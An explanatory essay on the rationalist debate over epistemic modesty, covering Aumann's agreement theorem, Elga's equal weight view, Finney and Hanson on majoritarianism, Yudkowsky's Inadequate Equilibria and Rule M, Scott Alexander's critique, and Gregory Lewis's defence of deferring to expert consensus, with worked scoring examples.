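# Epistemic modesty: the rationalist debate over Yudkowsky's Inadequate Equilibria

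## Deferring to others: the question and the debate before 2017

Epistemic modesty is the practice of basing your beliefs largely on what other people believe, especially experts, and giving little weight to your own view of the arguments. In autumn 2017, two writers disagreed about how far to take it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who founded the discussion site LessWrong, attacked modesty in a short book called *Inadequate Equilibria*. Gregory Lewis defended a strong form of it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site about how to do the most good. Many of the same questions had come up in the previous decade, in philosophy journals and on the blog Overcoming Bias.

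An uncle plans to bet against the shares of a large company. He has read its accounts, thinks other investors have underestimated its debts, and gives a 90% probability that the price will fall within a year. That probability is his credence in the claim. Facts about the company itself, such as its accounts and debts, are the object level of the question, and a judgement you reach by weighing them yourself is an inside view. His niece hasn't read the accounts. She points out that the people on the other side of his trade do this for a living and have read the same documents, and she asks how often amateurs who felt this sure were right. She is taking an outside view, a judgement based on how often people in your position are right. A cousin who is as likely as the uncle to be right about the shares is his epistemic peer on that question. A fund manager who follows the company all year is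 probably his epistemic superior.

Most people would side with the niece. But nothing in her argument is specific to shares, so she could also use it against the uncle's views on politics, religion or diet, and he could use it against hers. Admitting that you might be wrong doesn't settle how much to defer to other people. LessWrong's reference page *Modest Epistemology* distinguishes humility, which means expecting to be fallible, from modest epistemology. The latter is Yudkowsky's name for the views on which you should be very reluctant to trust your own reasoning over other people's, even when your arguments seem strong.

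### What the agreement theorem proves

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved a result that seems at first to show that the niece is right. Suppose two people start with the same priors, meaning that they would hold the same credences if they had the same information. Each then learns different things and updates by the rules of probability. If their resulting credences in some claim are common knowledge between them, those credences must be equal, so the two cannot "agree to disagree".

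Common knowledge is a demanding condition because each person must know the other's credence, know that the other knows hers, and so on without end. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson explains it in *Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* with a puzzle about two children who both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not her own. A teacher announces that at least one forehead is muddy and asks both children whether theirs is. Both say they don't know. When the teacher asks again, both know that their foreheads are muddy. Each has inferred this from the other's first answer, since a child who saw a clean forehead would have known immediately that her own was muddy.

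Credences also convey information in Aumann's setting. If the fund manager hears the uncle's 90% and stays at 40%, her 40% now takes his 90% into account, so he has to ask what she must know that kept her at 40%. She then learns something from his response. Between two ideal reasoners with shared priors, this exchange cannot settle until their credences match.

Real people disagree all the time, though, and the George Mason University economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson asked what that implies about them. In a passage that Econlib (2015) reprints, they describe another person's opinion as "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Cowen and Hanson (2004), in *Are disagreements honest?*, reviewed the theoretical work after Aumann and found the core result robust: honest truth-seekers with common priors should not knowingly disagree. The result doesn't apply to people without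 common priors, and Cowen and Hanson grant that much disagreement may come from each person's prior belief that he reasons better than others. But they object that people condemn this kind of self-favouring when they see it in someone else. They conclude that typical disagreements are dishonest, partly because people deceive themselves. One remedy they suggest is to look for observable signs that people are deceiving themselves about their own meta-rationality (skill at judging who, yourself included, is reasoning reliably) and to disagree only with those who show more of these signs than you do.

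Neither result shows that two real people who disagree should move towards each other. Aumann's theorem describes where ideal reasoners end up, but gives no procedure for people who aren't ideal. Even ideal reasoners needn't meet in the middle. A two-coin example by the cryptographer Hal Finney shows that both may end up more confident than either was at the start. Cowen and Hanson argue that people apply a double standard, but both parties can do that while one of them is right about the shares.

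### Equal weight and its limits

Philosophers were meanwhile working on the narrower problem of what to do when someone you regard as a peer disagrees with you. Adam Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which a peer's opinion should count as much as your own. He imagines that you and a friend watch a race, having agreed beforehand that you are equally good at judging such things. You become confident that Horse A won, and she becomes equally confident that Horse B did. If you could reasonably remain 70% confident that you were right, the disagreement alone would give you some evidence that you are the better judge. Over a hundred such disagreements, you would expect to have been right in about seventy and your friend in about thirty. You would then be extremely confident that you are the better judge, without having checked any of the results.

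Elga calls that absurd, and it is absurd even if your eye really is better, because comparing notes with her gave you no evidence of it. So your confidence should be 50%. Elga extends the argument from races to any claim that two people judge on the same evidence.

Under his full rule, you set aside your reasoning about the disputed question and consider how likely you would have thought it, in advance, that you would be right if a disagreement of this sort arose. That should be your credence that you are right. The rule does not always require splitting the difference. Suppose two friends work out their shares of a modest restaurant bill, and one gets $28 and the other $280. The friend who got $28 need not lower her credence to 50%, because she would have said beforehand that when the other person's answer looks insane, the other person has probably made a mistake. But if each finds the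 other's answer insane, and each has been right in half of their past disagreements of this kind, her credence should be 50%.

An obvious objection to the equal weight view is that it would leave nobody with any convictions, because thoughtful people disagree about nearly everything interesting. Elga answers with the example of two friends, Ann and Beth, who are at opposite ends of the political spectrum and disagree about whether abortion is permissible. They have also argued about whether humans have souls and whether rights belong at the centre of ethics, and Ann thinks Beth got most of that wrong. So even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann thinks Beth is less likely than she is to be right about it. Although Beth is clever and well informed, Ann doesn't count her as a peer on this question, so the equal weight view doesn't require Ann to give Beth's opinion the same weight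 as her own.

One objection is that Ann has no right to judge Beth less reliable because of opinions that Beth also disputes, and should treat the whole cluster of issues as one big disagreement. Elga replies that once Ann sets aside that much of her outlook, there is no fact about how reliable she thinks Beth is. He may well be right, but then the view gives clear answers about horse races and sums, while in the deepest disputes it either lets people discount their opponents for being opponents or gives no verdict. Where two friends share much of their outlook and differ only on abortion and a few closely linked questions, the view does require each to give the other's opinion significant weight. Elga thinks such cases make up only a small portion of disagreements about hotly disputed matters, though he still holds that the view requires much more deference than most people show.

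Thomas Kelly had taken a different view two years earlier, in a paper that Elga quotes and disputes. Kelly held that who is being reasonable typically depends on who has in fact evaluated the evidence correctly. If the evidence supports your conclusion and your peer has misread it, the two of you are not in the same position, and you may keep your belief. This is one form of the steadfast view, on which you may sometimes keep your belief when a peer disagrees. It is attractive as a theory of what the evidence supports but awkward as advice, because the uncle will take it as permission to go ahead whether he has read the accounts well or badly.

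### The argument on Overcoming Bias

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been arguing about all this for a long time when, in December 2006, Yudkowsky set out his side on Overcoming Bias, then a group blog. He called his target the Modesty Argument: when two people have talked over their reasons and still disagree about a question of simple fact, each should shift towards the other and keep shifting until they agree. (His 2017 book would replace this with a more formal target, Rule M.)

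He began by pointing out that five accurate maps of a city will agree with one another, but so will five maps that someone makes up without looking at the city, if he makes them match. Aumann's reasoners agree because each is trying to be accurate, whereas trying to agree may not make anyone accurate.

Yudkowsky conceded the mathematical point that if two people average their credences, their average score improves. Suppose he gives natural selection a 99% chance of being true, a creationist gives it 1%, and it is true. One standard way to score a forecast is to take the natural logarithm of the credence it gave to the truth, so that a perfect score is zero. Yudkowsky scores −0.01 and the creationist −4.61, for an average of −2.31. If both move to 50%, both score −0.69, so the pair's average improves greatly but Yudkowsky's own score gets worse. He was willing to call such a deal altruism,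 but he denied that someone who only wants to know whether natural selection is true should accept it.

The modest reply is that neither party can tell which of the two he is, so both should take the gamble. Yudkowsky answered that sometimes you can tell. People who dream don't know that they are dreaming, he wrote, "but when you wake you know you are awake". A dreamer may be just as convinced that he is awake, but that gives someone who really is awake no reason to doubt it. He also gave the example of a phone customer who had no reason to doubt his arithmetic, even though he went through five levels of Verizon support without finding anyone who understood the difference between 0.002 dollars and 0.002 cents.

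This is close to Kelly's position and has the same weakness, which Hanson attacked in the comments. He agreed that people sometimes face an opponent who is obviously wrong, but he argued that the impression of being in that situation is a very unreliable sign of it, and that people are far too quick to assume it. He said the Verizon dispute was a selected case, and that the company is probably right in most of its disputes with customers. He also didn't think he had to provide an exact recipe. If someone gives a claim a probability of 30% and its negation 90%, you can tell him he has made a mistake without knowing what he should believe instead.

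Another commenter made perhaps the most useful point in the exchange, that the Verizon customer could have had independent grounds for trusting himself, such as his scores on mathematics tests. Such evidence doesn't depend on who is right about the bill, so unlike the feeling of being awake, it meets Elga's condition. Yudkowsky ended without a general rule. He would use his own judgement about when to be modest, and he admitted that he couldn't fully explain where the Modesty Argument fails.

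Finney was more sympathetic to modesty, but he saw a problem in applying it one conversation at a time. In *Modesty in a Disagreeable World* he retells a joke about a rabbi who tells each of two quarrelling neighbours that he is right. When the rabbi's wife objects that they can't both be right, he tells her that she is right too. Someone who defers to whichever partisan he meets will likewise agree with people who contradict each other. Worse, he can predict these changes of mind, and if you know that talking to someone will raise your credence, you should have raised it already. Finney concluded that Aumann's theorem offers little guidance on controversial questions, and that people must decide them on other grounds.

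Finney's *Philosophical Majoritarianism* (March 2007) recommends that on most issues you start from the average opinion of humanity and depart from it only for very strong reasons. It is not enough that your own view seems sound, because overconfidence would make it seem sound anyway. Finney supports this with a bell curve of opinion whose peak lies some way off the truth. Suppose people are guessing a weight, the average guess is 100 and the truth is 110. Only people who guessed between 100 and 120 are closer than the average, and they are fewer than half because their guesses all lie on one side of the peak.

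The case for adopting the average opinion depends heavily on how opinions are distributed. A commenter asked what the distribution would look like for the age of the Earth in a town where half the people are evangelical Christians. If half say 4.5 billion years and half say six thousand, the average is about 2.25 billion, which nobody believes, and half the town would become less accurate by adopting it.

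Finney also had to explain why he held a doctrine that most people reject. He argued that he could make an exception here because overconfidence could hardly have drawn him to the view that he should distrust himself. Yudkowsky thought this reason was much weaker than the reasons for rejecting majority opinion about God or evolution, and said that anyone who made the first exception should also make the others. His objection seems right. Once the default has exceptions for strong reasons, most of the dispute is about which reasons count as strong.

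Hanson welcomed the proposal and then raised fifteen questions about it in *Challenges of Majoritarianism*. Some are technical but still matter, such as whether to take a linear or a geometric average of probabilities. If one person says 1% and another says 50%, the linear average is about 25%, while the geometric one, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one, is about 9%. Other questions concern whether to count babies, people who don't understand the question, the dead and the unborn. (In the comments under Elanor's *Believing in the Majority* (2007), on a Malaysian blog, Malik Imtiaz Sarwar wrote that making the majority view the default in his country would be "an invitation to mayhem".) Hanson also asked what to do when the average differs from the view of the obvious experts, or from the price in a busy speculative market. This question matters most for the uncle, because the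 average person has no useful opinion about the company's debts. The niece's argument therefore has to rely on the traders, and somebody has to decide who the right experts are. A few months earlier, Hanson had said that he usually went with the rough middle of expert opinion, and had called the choice of experts a "thorny issue".

Commenters raised another difficulty. If everyone adopts the average of everyone else's adopted opinions, nothing ties the average to the facts, and the same piece of evidence may be counted many times. The average has to be taken over opinions that people formed by weighing the evidence themselves, but nobody had a name for such opinions. In *Wire Disagreement Dilemma*, Nelson (2007) imagines three people locked in a room with a time bomb. You have what looks like an airtight proof that you should cut the red wire, and the other two each report an airtight proof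 for the blue. Nelson remarked that English has no short way to separate "I reasoned it out myself" from "someone smarter told me, though on my own I would have believed otherwise".

Finney (2008), in *Naming beliefs*, passed on Nelson's complaint and argued that the first kind of belief is often more helpful to know, for majoritarians as well as everyone else. According to the EA Forum's *Independent impression*, he invited readers to suggest a name, and Yudkowsky offered "independent impression". Your independent impression is the credence you hold on your own reading of the evidence, before allowing for what others think. Your all-things-considered belief is the credence you hold after allowing for their views. The uncle's impression might be 90% and his all-things-considered belief 50%. If he acts on his all-things-considered belief, he keeps his savings, and if he also reports his impression,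 his family learns that someone who read the accounts found something alarming in them.

Impressions and beliefs aren't always easy to tell apart. In 2009 Hanson asked whether something he had recently looked up in an encyclopedia was his impression or his belief. But the distinction removes one common objection to modesty, that it would leave nobody thinking for themselves. In his 2017 defence, Lewis made the same distinction, using the terms "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered".

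## Yudkowsky's case for judging the experts yourself

In 2006 Yudkowsky could not say in general when people should trust their own judgement over other people's. By 2017 he had a method for deciding case by case, which was to look at what the experts or officials gain and lose by their decisions and use that to predict where they will fail to make obvious improvements. In *Inadequacy and Modesty* (2017), the opening chapter of *Inadequate Equilibria*, he calls this inadequacy analysis and presents it as an extension of the economics of efficient markets.

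Yudkowsky starts from an old joke about two economists. One sees a $20 bill in the street, and the other says it can't be real because someone would have picked it up. That is bad advice on a quiet street. When he asked twenty young people, five had once found a $20 bill. But if you think a bill has been lying on the floor of Grand Central Station in New York for several hours, it is probably fake or glued down, or you are mistaken, because too many people who want $20 have walked past it.

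Yudkowsky agrees with the niece about the uncle's bet against the company. Investment firms hire people with physics PhDs to price shares, pay them more when they do well, and find out quickly whether they were right. Anyone who spots an error can trade on it, which helps to correct the price. He accepts the relative prices of heavily traded shares, over a few months, as his own beliefs. He disagrees with people who defer just as much to hospitals, universities and central banks, where few of these conditions hold.

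### Errors that nobody can profit from

Economists call a price efficient if you can't predict its average change. It may jump tomorrow, but as far as you can tell, the possible rises and falls average out to zero. Efficiency is relative to what you know, so a cleverer trader might find the same price predictable.

A price can also be visibly wrong without giving anyone a way to profit. Traders who think a share is too expensive can borrow it, sell it, and buy it back after the price falls. Nobody can do this with a particular house. Yudkowsky imagines a town with 10,000 houses for sale, 20,000 buyers who think prices can only rise, and 10,000 investors who expect a crash. The optimists bid against one another until half of them give up, while the investors can only stay away. Yudkowsky calls such a market inefficient but inexploitable. A house priced far too low would sell quickly, though,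 because the investors could profit by buying it. An amateur who thinks a house is overpriced may well be right, but one who thinks he has found a great bargain should suspect a hidden defect.

Adequacy is about whether a system achieves the good it could. Yudkowsky would call part of society adequate at saving 10,000 lives for $100,000 if it has already taken every obvious opportunity to do so. Medicine can be inadequate at curing some condition and still be inexploitable for money and fame, because thousands of ambitious people already compete for those. An outsider who knows of a better treatment shouldn't expect to get rich from it or to reform the profession. He may still be able to use it at home, as Yudkowsky did when he hung up 130 light bulbs to treat his wife's winter depression.

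### Why obvious improvements go undone

Yudkowsky sorts the causes of inadequacy into three groups. In one, the people who make a decision gain little by making it well. For instance, most hospitals publish no figures on how their patients fare, so preventing deaths doesn't bring them more patients.

Sometimes a person who knows better than others has no credible way to tell them. The owner of a sound used car worth $10,000 may get offers of only $8,000, because owners of bad cars also say their cars are sound. If he decides not to sell, bad cars make up more of the market and offers fall further. People who have discovered a real scandal have a similar problem, because everyone else with a cause is demanding attention.

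And sometimes everyone would gain if they all changed together, but anyone who changes alone will lose. Buyers use Craigslist, the classified-ad site, because the sellers are there, and sellers use it because the buyers are there, so a better site would start out empty. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The equilibrium is bad if everyone would be better off in another stable state.

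Yudkowsky's model of research funding shows how two faults can each keep the other from being fixed. Every project needs an academic to do it and a funder to pay for it. Academics want citations, and somebody will take up any visible project that earns at least 2 citations per workday, such as 80 citations for 40 days' work. Suppose at first that funders only want to do good, and will pay for anything that yields at least a year of healthy life per $100. Academics who want citations will pass over a project that would yield 1,000 healthy years per dollar but hardly any citations. But a single academic who cares more about lives than citations can do it, because the funders are eager to pay. A second such academic can take the next most neglected project, perhaps one that yields 500 healthy years per dollar.

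Now suppose that the funders want prestige. Yudkowsky measures it in microHawkings, millionths of the prestige of association with the physicist Stephen Hawking, and assumes that some funder will accept 20 of them per dollar, or one whole Hawking for $50,000. Academics and funders will then carry out only projects that offer at least 2 citations per workday and at least 20 microHawkings per dollar. A project that takes 200 workdays and $100,000 might produce 10 million years of healthy life, or 100 per dollar, but only 40 citations and 200,000 microHawkings. Academics can earn 400 citations elsewhere for the same work, and funders can get 2 million microHawkings for the same money. So an altruistic academic who wants to do the project won't find a funder, and an altruistic funder won't find a qualified academic.

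Yudkowsky concludes only that one person of ordinary means usually can't mend a badly inadequate system. Two altruists could if they found each other, and presumably one billionaire could by paying an academic enough to ignore citations. He admits the argument has gaps, since universities match researchers with funders far less well than a stock exchange matches buyers with sellers.

In the model, clever people can jointly leave an enormous benefit untouched, even if some of them are altruists. In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2017), Aaronson doubts that most failures need such an elaborate explanation. He estimates that about two thirds of his own struggles with bureaucracies traced back to a single person who could have solved the problem without making anyone worse off and chose not to. If his experience is typical, studying incentives won't reveal most failures,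 but that is hardly a reason to trust institutions more.

### How often to expect to be right

It is easy to invent explanations of this kind. In *Living in an Inadequate World* (2017), a later chapter, Yudkowsky warns careless readers that they "will detect inadequacy every time" they look for it. For example, US hospitals went on giving some newborns a harmful feeding formula. It would be a poor explanation that parents don't really care about their babies, because some drove for hours every month to fetch a better formula from Boston. Yudkowsky had been too cynical himself. After he had read attacks on string theory and experiments had ruled out 90% of the Higgs boson's possible masses, he bet $25 at even odds that physicists would not find the predicted particle. He lost, and decided to trust physicists more.

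He also thinks picking the right expert is much easier than becoming one, just as guessing which of four runners will win a fifty-kilometre race is easier than winning it. On Japan's monetary policy, he had decided which economists to believe, rather than devising a better policy himself. He suggests that a person might substantially improve on civilization's knowledge at most twice in a lifetime. About once a year, they might combine other people's neglected ideas into something that beats the standard solution for their own use. They can take a side in an existing dispute between experts far more often.

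Yudkowsky's programme is more cautious than the book's reputation suggests, but it depends heavily on picking experts well, which Hanson had called a "thorny issue" a decade earlier. Yudkowsky grants that many people who try to pick experts end up trusting faith healers. He thinks amateurs can choose well with reasonable effort if they have learned unusually good habits of reasoning, but people who trust faith healers may also think they have learned such habits.

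### Rule M

To address this problem, Yudkowsky asks how he would design a brain he expected to have some flaws. It would spend most of its time on the object level. It would spend less time assessing how reliable it and other people are, and would do so by recording who turned out to be right and judging its own failures by the same standard as theirs. It would have to use its flawed reasoning for both tasks, since it would have no other. He says that people who think more about their own competence than about Japan's interest rates are focusing on the wrong thing.

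Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, admired the book's account of institutions, but in *Book Review* (2017) he called its treatment of the outside view the biggest disappointment. He rightly found the advice on when to use that view vague. Knowing how to divide your time doesn't tell you what to believe when your reading of the evidence and your track record suggest different conclusions.

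Someone once suggested to Yudkowsky that we treat each person's brain as a black box that produces opinions. Since we all got our boxes at random, nobody should start by assuming that theirs is better than average. Yudkowsky replied that he hadn't assumed this. He had studied probability and the research on biases, practised correcting his own biases, and watched other people make mistakes he had learned to avoid. The rules of probability require you to use all the evidence you have, including what you know about your own methods. He thinks modest people would have him reduce all this to "I use a method that I think is good", which any crank could say, and then ask how accurate people who say that are on average.

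He states the principle behind this as Rule M. The rule concerns a very general belief X, such as "my way of forming beliefs is better than average", that covers more specific beliefs. X1 might be that the best way is faith in the Bible, X2 that it is faith in the words of Mohammed, and X3 that it is Bayes's rule, the formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. The people who hold any of these specific beliefs, taken together, have an average fallibility F. Rule M applies when most of them think that their own belief is unlike the others and that they are less fallible than the average in X. You must then put your own fallibility at F. You may condition only on being in X, and you may not ask how fallible the people in X3 are.

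This leaves out what a person knows about his own method. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people hold X. Ninety of them use methods that go wrong 60% of the time, and ten use a method that goes wrong 10% of the time. F is then 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10%, or 55%, which is the right figure for someone picked at random from the hundred. A person who knows that he is one of the ten should say 10%, but Rule M requires him to say 55%.

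Yudkowsky argues that this way of thinking leads to three absurd conclusions. One is that you should believe in God, or at least adopt the average credence of humanity, which he puts at perhaps 80%. When he asked the man with the black boxes why he didn't, the man answered "Just no." Yudkowsky wanted to know why he couldn't say "just no" to interpretations of quantum mechanics he rejects. The man might have chosen to defer only to eminent scientists, who mostly don't believe in God, but then believers could choose to defer only to their priests.

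Another consequence of Rule M is that the first superintelligent machine should conclude that it is a patient in a psychiatric hospital, since many patients have thought themselves far more intelligent than any human and all of them were wrong. The machine may remember engineers building it, but the rule doesn't allow it to use that memory.

The last is that you should give a probability of about 33% to being asleep now, because Yudkowsky estimates that people are awake only 67% of the time when they think they are. The 33% is probably too high, since people don't dream all night, but even 10% would be absurd. Yudkowsky made this remark about dreamers in 2006, and he now explains that he meant it to refute Rule M, though he didn't yet know how to write the rule down.

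Rule M is wrong as a general rule, then, and Alexander doesn't defend it. He gives a similar example. About half of Americans believe in creation, so by this reasoning anyone who believes in evolution should put the chance of being wrong at 50%. Pointing out that the best biologists accept evolution wouldn't help, because creationists can point to the best preachers.

But perhaps few modest people ever held Rule M. Yudkowsky wrote it for them, complaining that they hadn't formalized their views. Elga's equal weight view differs from Rule M because it lets you take your own training into account. Someone can give up Rule M and still defer to other people most of the time.

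### What the outside view is good for

Alexander's main complaint is that Yudkowsky hardly considers how often the outside view helps. Alexander's father used to come home from sales presentations convinced that he should buy a time-share, a right to use a holiday home for part of each year. His family would remind him that everyone who bought one regretted it, and he would answer that the salespeople had explained why theirs had no hidden problems. In the end he accepted that he was a typical example of the people time-share presentations impress, and he didn't buy, although he still found the presentation convincing.

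Alexander also discusses *The Three Christs of Ypsilanti*, a book about three psychiatric patients who each believed that he was Jesus. Each could see that the other two were deluded, but none concluded that he was deluded too. Alexander imagines one of them protesting that the Archangel Gabriel had told him who he was, and another dismissing voices as a common symptom of schizophrenia but trusting his own vision of the Holy Spirit as a dove. He has met healthier people who reason in much the same way. They agree that biased media distort most people's politics, but exempt themselves because they get their facts from Vox, a news site that cites studies.

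None of these examples justifies Rule M. Alexander's father could have used all his evidence and reached the same decision. The salespeople presumably reassured everyone, including the buyers who later regretted buying, so their reassurance didn't distinguish him from those buyers. The examples do show how easily people mistake a detail of their own case for evidence that they are an exception, and Yudkowsky would have those same people decide which details count.

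A modest person will ask what stops a crank from claiming to be an exception too. Yudkowsky answers with Flon's law, a saying among programmers that no language will ever make it difficult to write bad code. Yudkowsky sees no point in designing advice about reasoning to stop cranks, because they can misuse any advice. This is a fair point about cranks, but a simple rule about time-shares did stop Alexander's father, who isn't one.

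Yudkowsky also says that he would take modesty seriously if he saw its advocates outperform him and accomplish great things. Alexander calls these "very artificial goalposts", because modesty is meant to prevent stupid mistakes. He compares Yudkowsky to a rich investor who recommends always buying shares because nobody ever became a billionaire by not buying them. If you only look at great successes, you won't see the disasters that caution prevents. A fair test would count those disasters as well as the opportunities that modest people miss, and Yudkowsky doesn't attempt one.

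### Status and the fear of failure

Yudkowsky discusses why people are too modest only after arguing that modesty is wrong, because he thinks it bad form to explain away a view before answering it. He suspects that modesty appeals to people partly because of what he calls anxious underconfidence, a fear of failing that is out of proportion to the consequences and makes it comforting to hear that people like you never succeed. He once met someone who liked physics but was set on becoming a nurse because success at nursing seemed certain. Another person wanted to practise programming for three months before trying a single job interview.

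The other source he suggests is status regulation, the urge to slap down people who claim more status than others think they have. Yudkowsky says he doesn't feel this emotion and took a long time to notice it in others. When he told people in Europe that his research institute had avoided some of the bad incentives of universities, they seemed to hear him say that it was better than universities. He also observes that people who aim very high are often accused of overconfidence, while those who aim too low are hardly ever accused of underconfidence, though both are errors.

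This evidence is thin. Aaronson complains that in the last third of the book Yudkowsky recounts advice he gave people but removes the details, which makes it hard to tell whether the advice was good. People may also complain more about overconfidence because they encounter more of it. Yudkowsky himself says that internet commenters are often overconfident, although the people he advises in person are mostly underconfident.

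Alexander gives the example of John, who has never taken a mathematics class but says he has solved one of the hardest problems in computer science. We doubt John because people like him are almost always wrong, and his status need not be a reason. Yudkowsky might say that such doubts are status regulation only when they are mistaken. But then, Alexander suggests, it would be simpler to say that people have a rule of thumb that usually works and sometimes misapply it. This seems right in many cases, though people could be misapplying a rule of thumb and regulating status at the same time. The case against Rule M doesn't depend on either explanation, because the rule would be just as wrong if everyone who used it had good motives.

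### Whom Yudkowsky defers to

Yudkowsky does defer to some people, and he explains how he came to defer to his colleague Anna Salamon. They wanted to teach people to ignore sunk costs, meaning money or effort already spent that can't be recovered. Yudkowsky thought they should carefully write a script for local LessWrong groups. Salamon thought they should find some volunteers, improvise a session and see what happened. He explained that most attempts to teach such things fail, so he wouldn't learn much from watching one more failure. She understood his reasons and still disagreed. He spent about two months on the script, and it failed miserably when an experienced group leader tried it.

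This doesn't prove that Salamon's session would have worked, but a failure would have taken much less of their time. Salamon had heard all his reasons, and Yudkowsky was surprised to have been wrong in judging himself more likely to be right. He concluded that his meta-rationality was not particularly better than hers. He thought the conditions for Cowen and Hanson's argument about disagreement held in this case, and he became reluctant to disagree with her once she had heard him out. He treats the philosopher Nick Bostrom similarly. He had once been confident that Bostrom was wrong to stay in academia, but Bostrom went on to found a successful research institute there.

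Yudkowsky adds that the usual kinds of modesty would not have helped him with Salamon, because there was no majority to follow and an outsider would have said that he had the better record as a teacher of rationality. This is a good argument against deferring to reputation. But he learned whom to trust by running the project and watching it fail, and few people who disagree with a central bank or a medical authority can run a similar test.

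Some of his friends think everyone should treat everyone else as he treats Salamon, because we can't all be more meta-rational than average. He replies that the world would look extremely different if the average person were like Salamon or Bostrom. He expects the same is true of his book's readers, and promises to withdraw that claim if more than 30% of the world's population reads the book.

Alexander thinks this is probably true of the book's readers, but it bothers him. He compares it to a book that comes in a package marked for delivery only to Warren Buffett and tells its readers that they are great at investing and should buy lots of shares. The advice may be excellent for Buffett, but it doesn't help a reader who doesn't know whether he is Buffett.

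Of all Alexander's objections, this comes closest to justifying Rule M. Yudkowsky wants to condition on knowing Bayes's rule and using it well, but a reader may know only that he thinks he does. In the example of the hundred people, if thirty of the ninety wrongly believe that they use the better method, then forty people think they are among the ten, and those forty go wrong 47.5% of the time on average. Someone who can't tell which of the forty he is should use that figure, which he reaches by using all his evidence, as Yudkowsky recommends. It is not far below the 55% that Rule M would give him. To do better, he needs evidence that the thirty who are mistaken lack, such as a good record on questions whose answers are now known.

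Yudkowsky accepts part of this. In *Against Shooting Yourself in the Foot* (2017), the book's conclusion, he predicts that someone will horribly misuse his advice, and he expects it to help underconfident readers much more than overconfident ones. He tells readers to test their skills whenever they are likely to get an answer within a minute or a week. Those who do may find out whether they are underconfident or overconfident. But it can take years to learn who was right about an economic policy or a new treatment, and in the meantime readers still have to decide whom to believe.

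## Lewis's case for deferring to expert consensus

Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* argues for believing what the experts believe. His view, strong modesty, is that your credence in almost any claim should depend overwhelmingly on what your epistemic peers and superiors think, with your own conviction counting for no more than that of one other peer. You may still study the question, form an impression and argue for it in public. But when you bet, you should treat your impression as one opinion among many, because the others may know more than you do.

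Lewis exempts trivial questions, such as the colour of your desk, and personal ones, such as which music helps you work. He also allows that on some questions hardly anyone else has done the work. For example, he may be the world's leading expert on how many years of healthy life a doctor saves in a career. Even there, he asks whether a crowd of equally reasonable people would accept his methods, and he ends up less confident.

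### Adam, Beatrice and the tree

Adam and Beatrice are equally good at identifying trees. They argue about one tree until each knows everything the other has noticed. Adam still gives a credence of 0.8 to its being an oak, and Beatrice gives 0.4. Oliver, who knows nothing about the tree, hears both numbers and knows that the two are peers. He has no reason to favour either of them, so Lewis thinks he should say 0.6. Lewis thinks Adam and Beatrice should say 0.6 too, because the right credence on their shared evidence can't depend on which of them you are. Adam may feel that Beatrice hasn't grasped how strongly the leaves suggest an oak, but she is just as puzzled by him.

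Adam may object that he has seen the leaves and Oliver hasn't. Lewis replies that Adam's 0.8 already accounts for the leaves. If Adam starts from 0.6 and then moves up a bit because of the leaves, he counts them twice.

*Epistemic modesty* (2017), a blog post written independently a few days later, contains the same argument and a worry about where it leads. If one equal's disagreement can lower your confidence from 80% to 50%, the opinions of billions of other people should move you so far that no rational person could ever defy a consensus. Lewis would mostly accept that conclusion.

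One way to check the 0.6 is to score each credence by the square of its distance from the truth, which is 1 if the tree is an oak and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better. If the tree is an oak, Adam scores 0.04 and Beatrice 0.36, for an average of 0.20, while 0.6 scores 0.16. If it isn't, they score 0.64 and 0.16, for an average of 0.40, while 0.6 scores 0.36. Either way, the score for 0.6 is 0.04 lower than their average score. This margin is always the square of half the gap between the two credences.

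This result shows only that averaging beats copying Adam or Beatrice at random, not that it is the best rule. The 0.20 and 0.40 are what Oliver would score on average if he tossed a coin to decide which of them to copy. *Aggregating for accuracy* (2022) proves that only the straight average is guaranteed to beat copying someone at random, whatever the truth is. But the proof allows the truth to be any number, such as the years until an ice sheet collapses. When the truth can only be 0 or 1, any credence from about 0.56 to 0.63 beats the coin toss in both cases. And Oliver might do better on average by giving up the guarantee, if he knew how Adam and Beatrice had formed their credences.

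Yudkowsky had criticized this kind of argument ten years earlier in *The Error of Crowds* (2007). He argued that averaging does well because squared error penalizes large misses heavily. Averaging would do worse under a score with the opposite curvature, but nobody would take that as a reason to stop listening to other people. In the comments, he granted that averaging also improves the logarithmic score. His better point is that sharing reasons is different from averaging opinions.

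### When the middle is wrong

Symmetry requires Adam and Beatrice to end up with the same credence, but it doesn't determine which one. Finney's two-coin example shows that it can be far from the average of their initial credences. Someone tosses two coins out of sight, then shows one to you and the other to another person. Each of you has to say how likely it is that both are heads. You see heads, so you say 1/2, and she says 1/2 too. She would have said 0 if her coin were tails, so it must also be heads. You should therefore both move to 1, even though you are perfect peers and the average of your credences was 1/2.

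Lewis quotes this example in a footnote. In another footnote, he concedes that straight averaging "doesn't quite work", but says a more precise rule will give effectively the same results. Whether it does depends on what the two people know.

Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, propose multiplying the odds instead. If the two credences are p and q, the new one is pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)). Adam's 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1 and Beatrice's 0.4 is odds of 2 to 3, so the product is 8 to 3, a credence of about 0.73. This is exactly right if both started from even odds and then saw independent evidence. In that case, Adam's evidence favours an oak by 4 to 1, Beatrice's counts against one by 3 to 2, and about 73% of such trees would be oaks. Over many such trees, multiplying would have an average squared error of 0.198, against 0.215 for averaging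 and 0.255 for adopting one of the two credences at random.

Easwaran and colleagues also borrow a case from the philosopher David Christensen. A doctor is 97% sure of the right dose for a patient, and an equally good colleague who works it out independently is 96% sure. Averaging would make the doctor slightly less confident, which is the wrong response to a colleague who agrees. Multiplying their odds raises her confidence to 99.9%. This still treats the two doctors equally, since swapping their credences wouldn't change the result. Someone who holds the equal weight view therefore doesn't have to average.

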